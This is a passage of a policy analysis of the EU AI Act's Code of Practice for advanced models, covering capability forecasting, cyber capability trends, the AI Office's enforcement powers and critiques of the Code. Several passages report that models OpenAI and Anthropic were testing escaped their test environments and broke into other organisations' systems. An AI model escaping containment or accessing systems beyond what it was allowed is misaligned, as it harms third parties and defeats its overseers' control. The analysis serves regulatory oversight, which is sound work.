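US law matters as well, because many of the leading developers are American. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He worried that coordination could entrench the leading companies.

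The survey requires much less than Amodei asked for. Companies would answer an intermediary's questions without agreeing on standards or on how fast to develop models. The legal risk would rise if they used the results to decide together when to slow down, a policy that the heads of several leading companies endorsed in general terms that month. Even without such a plan, cautious lawyers might advise a company to give vague answers, and a few of those could spoil a survey this small.

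### What expert panels have predicted

The best evidence on how accurate pooled forecasts might be comes from panels run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term threats to humanity. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and most of the others were experts on particular risks. Some questions concerned AI progress over the next few years. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares those forecasts with what happened.

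Both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected this in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

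The same participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as cheap green hydrogen, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors. They misjudged AI in particular, and pooling their forecasts didn't correct the error. The median forecast of 89 superforecasters was still ten years late, as one would expect if most of them made the same mistake.

The institute's study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), had a similar result over a much shorter period. Between December 2024 and February 2025, it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test,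 later concluded that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

This error is more worrying for the Code, because biological weapons are one of its four specified risks and the forecasters were specialists. It also suggests that they misjudged the capabilities of the time, since a model that reached the level within months of the survey was probably already in development, and they had no access to it. Developers have access to their own unreleased models, so their forecasts should at least avoid this mistake.

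The study's median expert also put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, including success on the virology test. The estimate fell to 0.4% with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These figures can still guide planning even though the experts got the date wrong, because they describe the risk once models have those capabilities. But they are opinions about rare events, and a good score on a written test does not prove that a model can help a novice in a laboratory.

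The institute has since set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts and superforecasters repeatedly. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defined it as an AI system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but in a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

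Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, later compared its predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The group was small and known for expecting fast progress, so its error is weak evidence about experts in general, but it does show that shifting every forecast a few years earlier would not make them all accurate.

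### How the cyber trend kept shortening

Trends measured from test results avoid some of the problems of expert opinion, because forecasters can update them as soon as a new model appears. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured such a trend for hacking skills. It estimates how long a human expert would need to do the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided.

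In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. It later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that the newest models had exceeded the faster trend.

These revisions would make a large difference to a company's Framework. In the earlier estimate, a doubling time of eight months put the company's next tier about 22 months away. A doubling time of 4.7 months would put it about 13 months away. If the company needed a year to strengthen its security before reaching that tier, it would have ten months to spare under the first estimate but only one under the second.

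A result above the trend may reflect a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old rate, or an increase in the rate. Suppose the trend predicts that a new model will complete five-hour tasks, and it completes ten-hour tasks. The model is one doubling, or 4.7 months, ahead of the trend. Reaching 40 hours would take two more doublings, or about nine months at the old rate and six if the doubling time has fallen to three months. One or two new models are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so a careful company would include both in its forecast range.

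METR's work on software tasks provides a similar check on extrapolation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that the length of tasks that models complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months more recently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could complete tasks of about one hour. Just under a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours.

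Going from one hour to 12 takes 3.6 doublings. An extrapolation in early 2025 would have predicted this after 25 months at the slower, long-run rate or 14 months at the faster one. It took between 11 and 12 months, so the long-run forecast was more than a year too late and the faster one was less than three months too late. Even that smaller gap may be partly a measurement error, because METR has few long tasks and its results for the strongest models are uncertain. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was six hours, the faster trend predicted 10 months, which was slightly too early.

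### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company passing two levels of danger in quick succession. Its Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

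On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and said it did so as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, a little under seven months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

The case shows how fast a company can pass a tier, but it is not firm evidence about forecast error because there is no public estimate from February to compare with the outcome. The dates also depend on OpenAI's precautionary approach to uncertain results, so a less cautious company with the same models might have announced both levels later.

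Even so, the interval is short compared with the Code's procedures. A company could pass two consecutive tiers between annual reviews of its Framework, and a survey held every March and September would have had only one round in between. Because of the limit to one tier at a time, if OpenAI's two thresholds had been its tiers under the Code, it would not have had to forecast the Critical level until a model reached High in February. By then, a company that needed a year to prepare its security would have been five months late in starting.

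OpenAI did publish shorter-range warnings, and these were accurate. In June 2025 it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, and in July it treated its ChatGPT agent as High. In December 2025 it said it was planning as if each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and about two months later it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in that area. One reason it gave for the December warning was a rise in scores on hacking competitions, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The August 2026 announcement about Astra came 25 days before the decision.

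Companies can therefore predict their next models fairly well, probably because they have seen early results. But one or two months' warning, while enough to restrict access or arrange extra tests, is far too little to rebuild a company's security. Timeline estimates are most useful for safeguards that take nine months or a year to put in place, and forecasts that far ahead have been less accurate.

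### Whether rough ranges are good enough for planning

The argument against relying on forecasts is that when they have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated progress, which is the more dangerous error. Expert panels expected capabilities years later than they arrived, and the early trend estimate for cyber capabilities was too slow. A trend fitted to past models is influenced by a period of slower progress, and it cannot anticipate a new training method that suddenly raises scores. If companies treat these forecasts as reliable, they may start work on safeguards later than they would have without any forecast.

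However, exponential trends have held up well enough to give useful ranges, provided that companies update them. The invented company's forecast ranged from 10 to 23 months, with a median of 15. The Security Institute's revised doubling time of 4.7 months gives 13 months, which is within that range. The company would have been two months late if it had planned for the median, but would have had three months to spare if it had planned for the early end of the range.

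The range would have missed the actual date if the doubling time had fallen to three months, because the model would have reached the tier after about eight months. A company can guard against this by checking its past forecasts and widening its range at the early end. In the METR example, models made the predicted progress in about 80% of the time that the faster trend implied. If the company shortened the time to its earliest date by the same proportion, it would plan for eight months instead of ten. One case is far too little to establish a correction, but a few years of the Frameworks' dated estimates would provide better evidence.

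Preparing too late is also worse than preparing too early. Most of the security that a company builds too early protects its current models anyway, but a company that prepares too late cannot recover stolen parameters. On this evidence, a near forecast date is a good reason to start work on safeguards, but companies have little reason to delay that work just because the date is distant.

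## What the AI Office can enforce, and the dispute over the provisions' force

The AI Office's enforcement powers partly determine whether companies start work on safeguards when a forecast date is close. Those powers come from the AI Act, whose Article 55 mentions neither trigger points nor timeline estimates.

### What a signature is worth in law

A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code does not automatically break the law. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the AI Act or for obstructing an inquiry under it. To fine a signatory for omitting a forecast, it would have to show that the company had failed in a legal duty, most likely the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

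Article 55(2), which myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces, gives companies three ways to show that they meet their duties. They may rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They may follow that standard once it is published. Or they may show "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses.

Only a harmonised standard brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning the regulator assumes a company complies unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Article 55(2) does not support CSET's statement that the Code offers this presumption. In a dispute, a signatory would still have to persuade the Commission that following the Code was enough.

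The Code's legal role is also temporary. If a future standard covered model testing but not timeline estimates, a company could gain the presumption of conformity by following the standard, without estimating any timelines.

A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that signing would bring "increased trust". *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, predicted that signatories would face fewer audits and simpler information requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but they were still among the first companies to receive formal requests from the regulator.

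Signing the Code can make a company's position harder, because the company's Framework is a written record of what it considered appropriate. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine.

### The powers that began in August 2026

Mondaq's legal briefing *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how an inquiry can escalate. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents and other information that show whether it complies. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission can then require corrective measures and,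 in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Soares (2026) explains in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission can also ask the company to withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation.

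Under Article 89(2), businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for these businesses. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

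Evaluation may be the hardest power to use quickly. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. If AI models' hacking skills double every 4.7 months, such a delay could leave the Office testing a model that its developer has already surpassed.

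#### Older models

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Newer models get no such delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on them since August 2026. A company can't go back and run checks on a training run that finished in 2024, so for older models it can apply trigger points only to later changes.

The Commission treats successive versions of one pre-trained model as a single model, so a company could argue that the extra year also covers a 2026 version of a model it first released in June 2025, giving that version until August 2027. The argument does not apply to a model the company pre-trained later. It also does not affect the starting point for a timeline estimate, since Measure 1.1(2)(c) refers to the highest tier reached by "any" existing model, however old.

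### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

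Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview covered by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty had received questions about copyright and training data. The first group also received guidance on how outside evaluators should test their models. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

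The documents were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about a finished AI system that the Office supervises, but Mondaq reports that the rules for model developers include fines for not responding.

The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Public descriptions of the questions mention neither timeline estimates nor trigger points. However, companies whose models carry systemic risk also received questions on Article 55, and those may have covered testing during development. The monitoring questions are also relevant to forecasting, because signatories promise to use their best efforts to gather information for their estimates through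 such monitoring.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission had asked for details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

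KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, and that their replies arrived on 24 November. These details come from a small French technology site and need confirmation. If the Commission did ask about risk assessments, its question closely matches Measure 1.3 of the Code, which gives serious incidents as a reason to reassess a Framework.

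Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of early December, therefore, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings under these rules and fined nobody. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Soares quotes, thinks information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

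One earlier incident shows how much the Office relies on what companies tell it. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required.

### Whether the powers reach a model in testing

The incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers models that companies have not released, and officials have given two slightly different answers. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can already act against a company at the testing stage if the company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Under this narrower answer, the Commission could act if a model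 hacked a European company during a test, but not if a company skipped a check on a model that never left the laboratory.

Four members of the European Parliament disagree with both answers, arguing that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". One of them, Brando Benifei, led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus and described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market.

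The summer's incidents are a better test case for the Commission than an ordinary training run would be, because a break-in at another organisation is hard to describe as purely internal research. Article 2(8)'s exemption for research and testing also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which does not clearly describe an accidental escape.

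Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Checks at trigger points are part of risk assessment, so if the Commission won a case on this basis, checks before release would be backed by a binding duty. If it lost because of the research exemption, those checks would depend almost entirely on the signatories' promises.

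Even if the Commission won, it would have fewer tools before release, because it cannot withdraw or recall a model that is not yet on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a similar limit after release, since a company can claim to have shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests checking whether signatories are keeping their promises under the Code and clarifying which safeguards the regulator could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

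### Three hypothetical failures

#### No timeline estimate

If the company in the calendar example confirms its Framework on 22 February 2027 without the estimate for cyber offence, it clearly breaches Measure 1.1(2)(c). This is the easiest of the three failures for the AI Office to spot, because the Office can read the whole Framework by 1 March.

The Office would probably begin by asking the company to add the estimate. If the company refused, the Commission could use Article 91 to formally request any forecasts the company had made and its plans for computing power. But Article 91 gives the Commission a power to obtain information, and it is doubtful that the Commission could use it to make a company produce a new forecast.

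A fine for breaching Article 55 would be even harder to impose. The Commission would have to argue that a company with no idea when its models will become more dangerous cannot mitigate the risk in time. That argument is reasonable if the safeguards for the next tier take a year to build and the company has not started, but weak if they already work. More likely, the company could no longer rely on the Code for this part of its risk management and would have to convince the Commission that it had another adequate method.

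A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, might never send the Office a Framework, so the Office might not notice if the developer had made no estimate.

#### An estimate that proves badly wrong

Suppose the company gives a median of 15 months, with a range of 10 to 23, and one of its models passes the tier after six. The error alone breaches no measure, but the company may have breached Measure 1.3 if it learned in month 3 that progress had sped up and did not update its estimate. If it also lacked the safeguards for the new tier and carried on, it would have breached Measure 4.2. That would also give the Commission its best case under Article 55. An honest mistake is hard to punish because a fine requires intent or negligence.

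The Office might not find out in month 6. If the company keeps the model in-house, the first sign would be an updated Framework that forecasts the following tier. If the company doesn't update the Framework, the Office may not find out until the Model Report at release.

The Office might also suspect that the company never believed its own estimate. The Commission can fine companies for giving misleading information in answer to a formal request, but a Framework is not such an answer. The Commission could therefore formally request the test scores and training plans behind the estimate. If the company repeated a false account in reply, it would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. The company could object that its forecasts are irrelevant to its compliance with Article 55, but this would be hard to argue if its own Framework used them to schedule safeguards.

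#### A skipped trigger point

In the calendar example, the third check falls on 13 March 2027, when training reaches 2×10^26 operations. Skipping it would be a clear breach of the Code, because Measure 1.2 requires signatories to implement the processes in their Framework and run the lighter-touch evaluations at their trigger points.

The AI Office would not learn of the skipped check at the time, because the company does not have to send it the result of each check. But the company must eventually record the failure, because Measure 1.3 requires a periodic assessment that lists every instance when the company did not follow its Framework, with the reasons, and a plan to correct the problem if it could recur. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the text sets the interval at 12 months from the model's release. For a newcomer that releases its first model on 15 June 2027, the assessment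 is due by 15 June 2028, 15 months after the skipped check. The company must complete the assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence to the Framework "has been or will be materially undermined", but it may decide that one missed check is not material.

Measure 1.4 gives the Office access to the Framework and its updates but does not mention these assessments, so the Office would probably have to ask for them. An employee using the whistleblower tool might be a faster source.

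Once the Commission knew, it could request the company's testing records and evaluate the current model itself. That evaluation would not show what the model could do in March, unless the company had kept a copy from then. A fine would depend on the unsettled question of whether Article 55 applies before release.

The Commission would have a stronger case if the company skipped a check after release. For example, if the company gave a released model control of a web browser and ignored its own trigger point for new tools, the research exemption would not help because the model would already be on the market. The Commission could then restrict the model, though this would be hard to justify unless skipping the check had hidden a serious risk.

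### Judgments of the finished Code

#### Supporters

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards, but most of their statement is about what the Commission still had to do to make it succeed.

The chairs were especially worried about the AI Office's capacity. They supported a proposal to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. AFP put the Office's staff at about 125 in October 2026, well short of the larger figure if both counts cover the same work. The chairs also wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to scan the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work, and they wanted a dedicated foresight unit. Without one, companies could submit estimates with each Framework and nobody would compare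 them with one another or with events. The stocktaking of capabilities that the Office presented in November 2026 suggests that some of this work is now being done.

Another of their requests was a reporting channel for whistleblowers, and the Office has since launched a tool for this.

CSET, which did not help lead the drafting, judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". It cited a finding that fewer than half of the companies in one review reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. ALLAI, however, saw the Code as "leaning heavily on existing industry practices" and thought it formalised the existing policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

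The two claims are compatible, because CSET compared the Code with what most companies did, while ALLAI compared it with what the leading companies had promised. For the provisions examined here, each is partly right. Anthropic already had a rule on testing at set increases in compute, so trigger points were not new. The forecasts seem to go further than existing commitments, since the public frameworks of OpenAI and Microsoft still contain no dates. Giving a regulator the full Framework is also a significant change from publishing a policy that the company can rewrite on its own.

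CSET also expected the Code to have effects outside Europe, because training a separate model for each jurisdiction would cost too much. This argument is more convincing for checks during training, which cover a model wherever the company later sells it, than for release decisions, since a company can launch a model in the United States and hold it back from Europe.

#### Critics who find it too weak

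ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, took part in the drafting as a selected expert, and the organisation considered the Code a positive step overall. Its main objection is to the idea of an acceptable systemic risk. It considers all systemic risks unacceptable and sees only commercial reasons to release a model shown to be capable of easing the development of biological weapons or evading human control. If the concept stays, ALLAI wants companies to demonstrate the public benefit of a model they release despite such risks.

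The Act does not support the claim that the Code departs from the Act's aims here. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Act lets them sell models "with systemic risk" if they meet their duties. If every systemic risk were unacceptable, no such model could be on the market. But ALLAI rightly objects that companies set the tiers and acceptance criteria themselves under Measure 4.1, and it is also right that nobody has to show a public benefit.

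ALLAI was pleased that the drafters had dropped the tier for unacceptable risk, because it thought the earlier drafts let a company wait until a model was about to reach that level. The final text answers this concern by requiring a company to find the risks acceptable before it proceeds.

ALLAI also wrongly claimed that the Code requires no model-specific reporting before deployment. Commitment 7 requires a Model Report before a signatory places a model on the market, as ALLAI's summary of the chapter explains. A narrower complaint would be fair, because the final text no longer requires a report on each model during training, and a company acting in good faith can deliver most of its evidence up to three weeks after release.

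ALLAI's criticism of the exceptions to outside evaluation is accurate, although Appendix 2 sets conditions for a "similarly safe" claim. It also objected to closed-door workshops with developers late in the process. The drafters' notes show that complaints from providers influenced the cuts to reporting, but nothing published shows what was said in those workshops.

One of ALLAI's warnings was that the risks of models in internal use could "escape" through inadequate safety protocols or through development environments that fail to account for real-world consequences. Events in the summer of 2026 fit this warning fairly well.

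Even supporters of the Code complain about secrecy. CSET regretted that Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries only under limited conditions. ALLAI listed the publication requirement as a strength but questioned how much companies would disclose. The AI Office sees the complete documents, but this protects the public only if the office has the staff to read them.

Critics also disagree about which models the rules should cover. ALLAI worries that the threshold of 10^25 operations misses smaller models, such as one trained with 10^24 operations and then fine-tuned to manipulate people. The chairs feared that the threshold would cover too many models. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The Act's exceptions to the threshold partly address both problems. Judging by Virkkunen's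 figure of about ten companies, enforcement seems to have stayed within the range the chairs had in mind so far.

#### Critics who find it too heavy

Meta objects that the Code goes far beyond the scope of the Act. This is partly right about the forecasts, which Article 55 does not mention, but the objection is weaker for checks during development. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use, and a company can hardly assess development risks without examining the model during training.

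The usual reply is that nobody has to sign. This answers the legal objection, because a voluntary code can go beyond the law without changing anyone's legal duties.

In practice, companies may have less freedom to depart from the Code. The Commission has to judge whether a non-signatory's "alternative adequate means" are good enough, and the Code is the most detailed standard it has for comparison. CSET described the Code as a useful signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from companies that choose another route. If the Commission uses the Code as a benchmark, Meta may have to explain how it prepares for more dangerous models, even though it has not committed to forecasting them.
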